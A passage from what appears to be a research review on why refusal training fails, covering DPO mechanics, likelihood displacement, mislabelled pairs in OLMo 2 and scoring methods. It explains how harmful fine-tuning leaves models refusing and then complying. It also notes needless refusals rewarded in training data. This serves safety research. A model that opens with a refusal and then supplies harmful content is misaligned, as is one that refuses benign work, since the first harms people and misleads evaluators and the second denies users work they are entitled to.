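The chosen and rejected responses differ only from the switch onward, so a labelling error that swaps them trains the model to comply after refusing. In the earlier example, the stop token has probability 0.6 after a complete refusal and "To" has 0.1. If training on a mislabelled pair lowers the stop token's logit by 1 and raises the logit of "To" by 1, with the other logits unchanged, these probabilities become about 0.28 and 0.34.

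| After the complete refusal | Stop token | "To" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Refuse-then-comply answer marked as rejected | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Refuse-then-comply answer marked as chosen | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

If the label is wrong, DPO also raises the probability of every harmful token after "To". The refusal opening still gets no direct training signal, so checking only the openings might show no change.

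Such errors could arise in an ordinary pipeline. A scorer that checks only the openings would label both a plain refusal and a refuse-then-comply answer as refusals, so ranking them would require another criterion. Razin and colleagues broke ties between refusals with a general-purpose reward model. A reward model of this kind might score the longer and apparently more helpful answer higher, though nothing in their results suggests this happened.

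A labeller can also cause the problem without misreading either response. If both are harmful, a labeller asked to pick the better one may well choose the one that begins with a refusal. If the rejected response is "Sure. First, [harmful instructions]", the two responses begin differently. DPO then raises the probability of the refusal, the switch to compliance and the harmful content that follows, as would SFT on the same chosen response.

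### Pairs of two refusals

The best-documented failure caused by the choice of pairs involves pairs in which both responses are refusals. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals became the chosen responses. Because the models already refused most unsafe requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

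DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell by more than half. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. Breaking the ties at random instead of with a reward model made little difference, so the reward model's preferences among refusals do not explain the result.

The immediate cause was likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses even as the loss improved. Razin and colleagues first reproduced it with answers one token long. In each of ten runs, they trained OLMo-1B on a different single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

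Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden embedding and the token's own vector. Training on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they have in common. The remaining direction may have little to do with saying no, and moving along it can make "Yes" more likely.

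For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k}} \right\rangle - \left\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \right\|^2 .$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding just before the model writes token $k$, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The exact theory weights each pair of positions differently, but the score sets all the weights to one for simplicity.

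The simplification still predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every case, the higher a group's score, the further the probability of its chosen responses fell. Neither the edit distance between two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the fall.

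In the safety data, pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on either type of matched pair alone lowered refusal rates. When only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores were kept, DPO raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but with larger shares refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the decline, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

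Razin and colleagues describe models that complied with requests they had earlier refused twice. This is mostly outright compliance, with probability moving away from refusals altogether, rather than responses that begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer.

The score also points to a difficulty with rejecting refuse-then-comply answers. Let $A$ be the sum of hidden embeddings over the chosen refusal. A rejected response that repeats the refusal and then turns harmful has the sum $A + B$, where $B$ comes from the harmful part after the first token of the switch. Its CHES score is

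$$\langle A, A+B \rangle - \|A\|^2 = \langle A, B \rangle .$$

A direct harmful answer with the sum $C$ scores $\langle A, C \rangle - \|A\|^2$, so if $B$ and $C$ are similar, the repeated refusal raises the score by $\|A\|^2$. Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive in Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so $\langle A, B \rangle$ would probably be positive too, and larger for longer harmful endings. By this measure, the pair that trains most directly against the switch is also one of the more likely to lower the probability of the refusal. This prediction uses the unadjusted score, and an experiment could contradict it.

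### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another account of where lost probability goes. When training lowers a token's probability without a chosen token to raise at the same position, it lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its own token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. They prove for a simple classifier that this token always gains probability, and that much of the probability lost elsewhere goes to it. They call this the squeezing effect.

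A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes one large step (of size 1 on the logits) against the last one. The probabilities become about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than 0.01, but the most likely token gained 0.10, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens. If the developer wanted one of those two, training made it less likely too.

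The effect is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. This is common in off-policy training, where people or other models wrote the answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the effect to these "easy negatives". It argues that DPO's gradient weight often shrinks too little to protect the model from them. A harmful answer in another model's style is one example of an easy negative.

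Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. During DPO, the probabilities of the chosen responses, the rejected responses and reworded versions of both all fell. To find out what had risen instead, they recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than the chosen responses' log-probability had risen under SFT.

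This measurement matters for refusals because it was made on the chosen text. In an ordinary safety pair, the isolated downward pushes occur within the harmful answer, after words such as "Sure. First,". Where the two answers first differ, the chosen and rejected terms cancel for every token except the two that differ, so no direct squeezing occurs there. If squeezing also affects the text of the chosen refusal, as it appeared to affect the chosen responses in these experiments, it should strengthen whatever the model already tends to write after each part of a refusal.

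The expected effect of squeezing after a refusal opening therefore depends on the starting model. If the stop token is already the most likely continuation of a complete refusal, squeezing should make the model stop more reliably. If a switch such as "However, to do it" is most likely, squeezing should make refuse-then-comply answers more common. Ren and Sutherland did not test either case. Their result also doesn't separate the effect of squeezing from the direct upward push on the chosen response, which makes some of the same tokens more likely.

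Squeezing could also make a rejected refuse-then-comply answer less useful for training. If a person wrote the harmful ending in words the model would rarely use, lowering the probability of those words after "To do it," could raise the probability of the model's own wording of the same harmful content. This risk would be smaller if the answer were sampled from the model itself, because training would then lower the probability of text the model was likely to write.

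Ren and Sutherland's own remedy was to include the rejected responses in SFT alongside the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses were more likely before DPO. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, it won 60% after four passes. This is a reasonable trade-off for general questions, where a rejected answer may still be decent, but in refusal training it would mean first teaching the model to write the harmful answers.

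Later work has done more to extend the theory than to test refusals. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the same negative gradients occur in machine unlearning and in some reinforcement learning methods. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified setting to model the rejected term as ordinary training with a negative learning rate, and proposes a change to the optimisation that counters squeezing.

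### Where the answers come from

If unlikely text and telltale style cause trouble, pairs that a model writes for itself should work better than pairs drawn from several models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More is Less* on six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model went through SFT that included safety data, then DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts. Only the source and labelling of the pairs varied. The researchers then gave each model harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o rated 5 out of 5 for harm.

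| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own answer rejected | Pool of 11 models, reward model labels | Pool of 6 models, reward model labels | Own answers only, reward model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 39% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 30% | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 40% | 29% |

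Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest harm rate in every row, and using GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses gave the highest. In the GPT-4o pairs, the chosen response had the unfamiliar style, the reverse of the "GUIDE" example, but a difference in style can distinguish the two responses whichever one is unfamiliar. The DPO loss on these pairs dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the chosen and rejected responses apart almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial cues instead of safety.

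The comparison with GPT-4o is harder to interpret because those pairs always marked GPT-4o's answer as better, without checking that the model's own answer was less safe. Many pairs may have contrasted two refusals, and some may have ranked the less safe answer higher. A reward model labelled the pairs in the other three columns, which makes them a fairer test of the effect of source alone. In those columns, the average harm rate was 14% with a model's own answers, against 22% and 28% with the two pools. This is a substantial advantage, but each figure is based on 100 answers, and a gap such as Qwen-2-7B's 27% against 30% could easily be chance.

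It also remains unclear which cues the models used. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible cues from a related dataset that used human-preferred answers as the chosen responses. The harm rate was 51% before these changes, 49% after equalising average length, 60% after cleaning up formatting, and 53% after matching the relevance of the answers. Safety was best when the classifier could tell the two answers in a pair apart moderately well, presumably because answers that are too alike carry little information about safety.

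These harm rates cover all answers, including any that open with a refusal. Wang and colleagues also report how many answers contained none of a list of refusal phrases. If there were more harmful answers than answers without a refusal phrase, some harmful answers would have to contain one. Harmful answers are never the larger group in their results, so the totals don't establish whether any answers refused and then complied.

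The source of the chosen response also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two kinds of chosen refusal in safety pairs for a small model from the video company Bilibili. People wrote one kind, and the SFT model wrote the other when a system prompt told it to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and Li and colleagues report that training it to prefer them made it refuse too much and forget other abilities. Self-generated refusals avoided both problems, so the team used those.

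The report gives no figures for this comparison. In its example pair, the human-written refusal is a short, generic apology, while the model's own refusal names the danger and suggests a safe alternative, so the content may have mattered as well as the source. The finding agrees with Wang and colleagues on the value of on-policy data, but the harm it describes is excessive refusal, and the comparison varied the chosen responses rather than the rejected ones.

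### Swapped labels in OLMo 2

The most direct evidence that particular pairs cause harmful behaviour comes from OLMo 2, whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with a set of harmful requests after SFT. After DPO, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction.

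The researchers traced the change to individual pairs by comparing activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text. For each of 150 test prompts, they subtracted the average activations for a safe answer from those for a harmful one, then averaged the results into a single direction. They computed a similar difference for each of the 378,341 training pairs, chosen response minus rejected response, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the harmful direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it.

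To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and ran DPO again from the SFT model.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.63% | – |
| Remove pairs at random | 6.67% | 13% |
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 2.86% | 63% |
| Swap labels at random | 4.96% | 35% |
| Swap labels on the top-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 78% |

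Removing the top-ranked pairs worked far better than removing random ones, which is strong evidence that those pairs contributed to the behaviour. Random swaps alone achieved a 35% reduction, so correcting the top-ranked pairs does not account for all of the 78% reduction from swapping. When the researchers swapped only 12,000 labels, swapping the top-ranked pairs left more harmful answers (6.33%) than swapping random ones (5.16%). Swapping 30,000 labels also lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever pairs they chose.

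The error came from an ordinary production process. For each prompt, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 models, had GPT-4o score them, marked the best-scoring answer as chosen and picked the rejected response at random from the rest. Removing every pair linked to the four most over-represented source models cut harmful answers to 2.33%, and to 1.17% under another ranking method. The source of the answers therefore mattered here too, but apparently because certain models supplied compliant answers that were marked as chosen, rather than because of those models' style.

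Whether the top-ranked labels were all mistakes depends on what the developer wants the model to refuse. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web account of the study from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, summarises the five highest-ranked pairs. In one, the chosen response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response declines to write it. Some developers would accept that label. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which suggests the data also rewarded needless refusals.

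Xiao and Aranguri show that rejecting refusals in favour of compliant answers can teach a model to comply, though they counted harmful answers without separating those that began with a refusal. The same mechanism would apply to mislabelled refuse-then-comply answers, but they didn't measure how often these appeared in OLMo 2's data.

### Do models learn the harmful half from rejected responses?

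When a harmful answer is correctly marked as rejected, preference training gives the model no direct incentive to copy it, because each of the answer's own terms in the loss pushes down the probability of the corresponding token. This conflicts with the simplest form of the conjecture that preference training teaches a model both halves of a refuse-then-comply answer, the refusal from the chosen response and the harmful content from the rejected one.

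Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of the rejected response fell fastest, and that reworded versions of it fell faster than reworded versions of the chosen response, although neither set of rewordings appeared in training. Lowering the probability of one answer therefore tended to lower the probability of similar answers. But they scored each answer directly after the prompt, and didn't check whether the same content also became less likely after a refusal, which is where it appears in refuse-then-comply failures.

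*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) studied the chosen and rejected terms of the DPO loss separately. The rejected term had no clear role in steering the model towards its final answers on prompts like those in training, but it did shape the answers to unfamiliar prompts later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than SFT. Rejected responses can thus affect behaviour outside the training data, for better or worse, without the model imitating them.

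A weaker form of the conjecture is still plausible. Rejected responses might indirectly make a harmful second half more likely, either by lowering the probability of the stop token after a short refusal or by shifting probability towards a harmful continuation that the model already favoured. In both cases, the model would have learned the harmful content in earlier training, and the preference pair would only have changed when the model produced it.

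Testing this requires changing only the rejected responses while keeping the prompts and chosen refusals fixed. Wang and colleagues changed the source of whole pairs, Li and colleagues changed the chosen refusals, and Xiao and Aranguri removed or reversed entire pairs, so none of these experiments isolates the effect of the rejected responses. An informative test would replace [harmful instructions] in the rejected responses with harmless text of similar length and style. If the post-refusal harm rate stayed the same, the model could not have learned the harmful half from the rejected responses. If it rose, training against the harmful responses had been protecting the model after a refusal as well as before one.

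## Measurements of what follows a refusal opening

Researchers seldom measure the post-refusal harm rate directly. More often they compare a model's predictions before and after safety training, token by token, to find where in an answer the predictions changed. Later work on shallow alignment builds on the comparison Qi, Panda and colleagues made in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), though they note that others had recently seen similar patterns.

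### Predictions along a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues started from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each. They then compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their aligned versions, meaning the chat models that had gone through safety training. None of the four models wrote anything. At each position $k$, a base model and its aligned version read the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and each assigned probabilities to the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

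$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose "I" and "Sure" are the only possible first tokens, and safety training has raised the probability of "I" from 0.02 to 0.98. The divergence at that position is then about 3.7 nats. If the two models make identical predictions a few tokens later, the divergence there is zero.

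For both Llama and Gemma, the aligned and base models diverged much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. This is good evidence of shallow alignment when a harmful answer is already under way. From the second token on, the preceding text is the start of a harmful answer, so low divergence means that the aligned model would continue it much as the base model would. The measurement doesn't cover what follows "I can't help with that", which is where a refuse-then-comply answer starts to comply.

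Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the answers used in each training method. People who write answers for SFT rarely write one that starts harmfully and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise. The RLHF part of this explanation doesn't apply to refuse-then-comply answers. A model prone to them would produce them during RLHF because it opens with refusals so often, and a reward model that scored the whole answer could penalise them.

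### Supplying the first words of a refusal

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues is closer to the refuse-then-comply failure. They supplied the first words of a refusal, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers from the two base models.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
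| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The aligned versions gave no harmful answers after any of these refusal openings.

Apart from the first row, these figures are close to post-refusal harm rates for models with no safety training. They suggest that a base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. If training made the base Llama model begin every answer with "I cannot" and changed nothing else, its harm rate would fall from 68.6% to 16.4%, and every remaining harmful answer would begin with those words.

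However, a two-word opening is not always a refusal. "I cannot" might continue "recommend this highly enough", and "I apologize" might continue "for the short answer". This ambiguity may explain much of the drop between the shorter and longer openings. It also means that some of the 16.4% may contain no refusal.

The aligned Llama model gave no harmful answers after "I apologize", so its training must have changed some of what follows those words. That change could still be shallow, because a model that learned only to continue with "but I cannot" would already cut its harm rate from 14.4% to about 2%.

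The aligned Llama model also did well when it chose its own first words, giving no harmful answers. It opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, or roughly 317 refusals. If up to about 1% of such refusals truly turned harmful, a sample of this size could still show none by chance. The model's alignment was shallow by the KL measure, so shallow alignment does not imply that a model will abandon its own refusals, even if it is easily led to continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

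### How firmly a model continues what it has started

Lyu and colleagues found that next-token probabilities rose along both refusals and harmful answers in two base Llama models. They present this as support for their theorem about early tokens. They averaged over 256 harmful requests, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer.

A base model therefore tends to continue whichever kind of answer is already in its context. This makes it less likely to switch from refusing to complying, but also less likely to return to refusing after it has switched. The measurement doesn't show how often the switch happens, because it gives the probability of only one exact token. If the next token of a refusal has a probability of 0.5, the remaining probability might all go to other wordings of the same refusal, or some of it might go to "However, to do it". Lyu and colleagues also found that an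 aligned model can produce harmful content after someone interferes with a refusal already under way, but this doesn't establish how often a model switches on its own.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) isolates DPO, which neither set of curves does. It measures how strongly training has suppressed the harmful token at each position up to 128, along 200 rejected responses from a test set. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the paper's proposed method. The comparison is meant to show that standard DPO is shallow, but the 3.3 also suggests that standard DPO lowers the probability of harmful tokens well beyond the opening, and so that the invented run in which DPO changed only six tokens is an extreme case.

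Here too, the preceding text was a harmful answer rather than a refusal. A researcher could test whether the suppression carries over by placing the same harmful tokens after a complete refusal and measuring how far DPO lowered their probability there. If the suppression were nearly as strong, the missing term in the DPO loss would matter little in practice.

### Counts of refusals that turned harmful

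Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most direct counts in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a paper mainly about a way to protect models during fine-tuning. They took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a code-writing model that already refused most harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on 300 harmful requests from the CyberStrike dataset, each paired with an answer that complied. They then tested it on 110 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and grouped these by the probability of a refusal opening. The last column below gives 95% Wilson intervals, which allow for the small number of requests.

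| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Refused, then gave harmful content | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60–98% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 | 76% | 65–85% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 | 69% | 51–82% |
| All | 110 | 83 | 75% | 67–83% |

Three quarters of all requests ended in a refuse-then-comply answer. The post-refusal harm rate was at least as high, because its denominator includes only the requests that the model opened with a refusal. The share falls with each band of more likely refusal openings, but the intervals overlap so much that the fall could be chance. The safer reading is that even a near-certain refusal opening gave little protection in this model.

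The probability is an estimate. Elsewhere in the paper, Tian and colleagues compute it by adding up the probabilities that the model begins with each of 22 complete refusal phrases, which they had reviewed by hand. The grouping presumably uses the same sum. This sum misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts some openings twice if one phrase on the list is the beginning of another. The probability in the lowest band may be an undercount. If the true probability were at most 0.6 and the model sampled its answers, the chance of nine or more refusal openings in ten answers would be less than 5%. The model might instead have picked the most likely token at every step, which would also make refusals more common than the probabilities suggest.

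It is surprising that the refusal openings survived the fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens changed most. In Tian and colleagues' main experiments, which used a different harmful dataset and other test requests, the average probability of a refusal opening in the same Qwen model fell from 0.86 to 0.05. In the CyberStrike run, that probability was at least 0.3 for every request and above 0.6 for most. If the grouping used probabilities from before the fine-tuning, the bands would describe the original model, but the 83 answers that refused and then turned harmful would still be evidence that some refusal openings survived.

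This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs. The original model gave harmful answers to only 8% of 198 HarmBench requests about cyberattacks, so the fine-tuning probably produced most of the failures. This is strong evidence that a fine-tuning stage with no preference training can make refuse-then-comply answers common.

The 300 training answers taught the model to comply, the reverse of what a developer teaches in safety training, so this result is not evidence that SFT on refusals has this effect. The model had learned its refusals earlier, and released models usually go through a mixture of SFT and preference training, as Qi and colleagues point out. The counts therefore show that a later stage can change how refusals end while leaving their openings in place. They can't show whether the earlier stages had left the endings easy to change.

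### How scoring hides the failure

Tian and colleagues could count these answers because their judge model scored the text after the refusal, which many scorers don't do. The method that needs the least compute looks for refusal phrases in the first words of an answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method's results with those of judge models that read the generated text. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. Phrase matching underestimated Claude Opus 5's refusal rate, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model opened its refusals more conversationally.

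A judge that reads the whole answer can still miss a refuse-then-comply failure if it is instructed to check only whether the model declined. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of refusal and vocabulary, counts an answer as a refusal if any sentence in it declines, even if the requested content follows. That definition is sensible for studying when models refuse, but anyone who reads the resulting rate as a measure of safety will count refuse-then-comply answers as successes.

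*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instead counts "safety-washed compliance", in which a disclaimer precedes the harmful content, as compliance. This gives a sounder harm rate, but it groups these answers with those that began with "Sure". *SomaliBench Eval* also gives each answer a single label: refused, complied or unclear. A single label can record how an answer opened or how it ended, but not both.

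Length limits cause a different error. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal from the aligned Llama model, and scoring only the first 50 tokens would have covered about 15% of it. When Menezes and colleagues compared their Portuguese model with four others, a 512-token limit cut off up to 32% of a model's answers, and they regenerated all the answers with a limit of 1,024. Tian and colleagues count truncated answers as failed attacks and keep them in the denominator. This rule is cautious for comparing attacks, but it can make a model look safer because an answer that refuses at length and then begins to comply is more likely to reach the limit.

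### How scoring invents the failure

Separate labels for refusal and harm solve the problem in principle, but an error in either label can make an answer look like refuse-then-comply when it isn't. *Which Words a Model Fears* also uses GuardReasoner-8B, a safety classifier that gives both labels. On 2,250 answers labelled by people, its refusal label matched theirs 95.1% of the time, and it mislabelled 5.8% of non-refusals as refusals. If that error rate also held for harmful answers, a model that complied outright with 100 harmful requests would appear to have refused and then complied about six times. An error of this size could account for all of a reported rate of 5%, but not for the 75% in the CyberStrike run.

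The harm label has a similar weakness. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses the WildGuard classifier and reports that its harmful label also covers answers that only begin to comply or that repeat the request. A refusal that restates the request might be mislabelled in the same way. Researchers also can't infer the harm label from the refusal label. When a base version of Olmo 3 didn't refuse an unsafe prompt, WildGuard labelled only 62% of its answers as harmful.

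Phrase matching can also label harmless text as harmful. In their tests of continued answers, Lyu and colleagues let the model write 50 more tokens and counted the result as harmful if no refusal phrase appeared. This rule would count a harmless change of subject as harmful and miss a harmful passage that included "I'm sorry". Phrase lists also miss refusals that are worded differently. Six answers matched no phrase on the list used by Menezes and colleagues, but four of them were refusals.

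Broken text can also mislead an automatic scorer. Tian and colleagues trained a Mistral model with an existing defence, and on coding tasks it repeatedly wrote "I'm sorry, but I can assist with that that that that that". A scorer might label this a refusal, or an apology followed by compliance, although it is neither.

### Judges that decline to score

A judge model's own safeguards can stop it from scoring a harmful exchange. Menezes and colleagues discovered this while using Claude to score answers to a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general benchmark with a small safety category. For every model tested, the judge declined to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer contained. The software averaged the other four, and the report didn't show that two were missing. The researchers then found the same gap in all eight of their project's earlier reports that used the benchmark.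 They now print the number of scored items beside each average.

The judge declined to score the same two items every time, so the models were still compared on the same requests, though only four of them. The bias would be worse if a judge declined more often when the answer itself was harmful. Suppose 100 answers open with a refusal and 20 of them go on to give harmful content. If the judge declines to score half of those 20 and scores everything else correctly, the measured post-refusal harm rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%, instead of 20%.

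The remedy is to have people label any answers the judge declines to classify, as *SomaliBench Eval* did for 34 of its 800 answers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge declined to classify 0.5% of answers, and a safety filter blocked the request in another 2% of cases. These shares are small compared with an overall refusal rate of 77%, but they could matter for a failure that occurs in 1% or 2% of answers.

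The judge's instructions can affect the measured harm rate more than its refusals do. Menezes and colleagues cite a study of 400 HarmBench requests in which changing a single judge model's prompt shifted the measured harm rate by up to 24.2 percentage points. Comparing post-refusal harm rates from two papers is therefore risky unless both used the same judge with the same prompt.

### Rates in released models

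Some evaluations have a category for mixed answers, but it rarely matches this failure. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, "partial compliance" means general information that nobody could act on, with no refusal wording, which is almost the opposite of a refuse-then-comply answer. Tian and colleagues use a "partial refusal" label from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, but they apply it to safe requests, where content after a refusal does no harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* uses harmful requests and covers recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Its compliance rates run from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. These rates combine full and partial compliance, and a partial answer might contain a refusal at the start, at the end or not at all.

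None of these evaluations gives a post-refusal harm rate on ordinary harmful requests for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest figure is the gap between the two refusal rates for GPT-5 mini, which implies that at least 11.9% of its answers opened with a refusal phrase but didn't count as refusals. If both rates cover the full pool of 7,664 prompts, that is about 900 answers. Only 601 of the prompts were harmful (5,914 were benign and the rest controversial), so at least a third of those answers must have been to benign or controversial prompts, and the true share may be far higher. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as a refusal only if two judges agreed. The figure is good evidence that a recent commercial model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, but it doesn't establish that the model does so when the answer would be dangerous.

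Commercial systems are also harder to measure than open models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes three places where a refusal can occur: a classifier that stops the request, the model's own text, and a filter that checks the output. If the output filter removes the harmful half of an answer, the user is safer, but an outside tester will see only a refusal and miss the model's failure.

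Even a reliable failure rate for a released model would reflect every stage of its training. To find the stage that produced the failure, a researcher would have to give the same requests to the base, SFT and DPO models and score their responses in the same way. Few developers apart from those of OLMo 2 publish these intermediate versions.

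## Comparisons of supervised and preference training

Researchers who can't get the intermediate versions of a released model can instead train copies of one starting model in different ways and see which copies refuse and then comply.

### The decisive experiment

At least four copies would be useful. All of them would learn from the same set of refusals, with rejected responses added only for DPO.

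| Copy | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | SFT on the refusals | None |
| B | SFT on the refusals | More SFT on the same refusals |
| C | SFT on the refusals | DPO, with the same refusals as chosen responses |
| D | None | DPO on the same pairs |

B and C both get a second stage, so a difference between them would come from preference training rather than from extra training alone. D shows what DPO does without SFT before it. If C and D often refused and then complied while A and B rarely did, the contrast with rejected responses would be the likely cause. If all four did this equally often, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the refusals or the starting model.

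Besides labelling refusal openings and harmful content separately, the researchers would have to account for the copies refusing different requests. They could compare only the requests that every copy begins by refusing. They could also start each copy's response with the same refusal, as Qi and colleagues did with base models, although a copy might never write that opening itself.

The experiment would need a large set of harmful requests. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% post-refusal harm rate from a 10% rate at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 430 refusals from each copy. Distinguishing 1% from 2% would take about 2,300.

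The outcome has several names in the literature, including mixed response, leaky refusal and partial refusal. Some of the relevant measurements come from work on other subjects. Five comparisons from 2026 each implement part of this design.

### Answers that both refuse and answer

The comparison with the most useful scoring involves harmless questions about images. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 900 questions that the accompanying image couldn't answer, so the right response was to decline. They trained each model on a set of 10,000 examples with SFT, DPO, ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss) and SimPO (a preference method that needs no reference model).

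A judge model gave each answer a main label, such as refusal or attempted answer. It also flagged answers that contained both refusal language and a substantive attempt to answer. The table gives results for prompts that contained only the image and the question.

| Model | Share of answers | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | Refused | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
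| InternVL3-2B | Mixed | 1.8% | 27.9% | 2.1% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Refused | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | Mixed | 1.6% | 17.1% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Refused | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mixed | 2.4% | 17.7% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 2.6% |

SFT made mixed answers common in all three models without using any rejected responses. A model can therefore start combining refusals with answers without being trained to contrast chosen and rejected responses.

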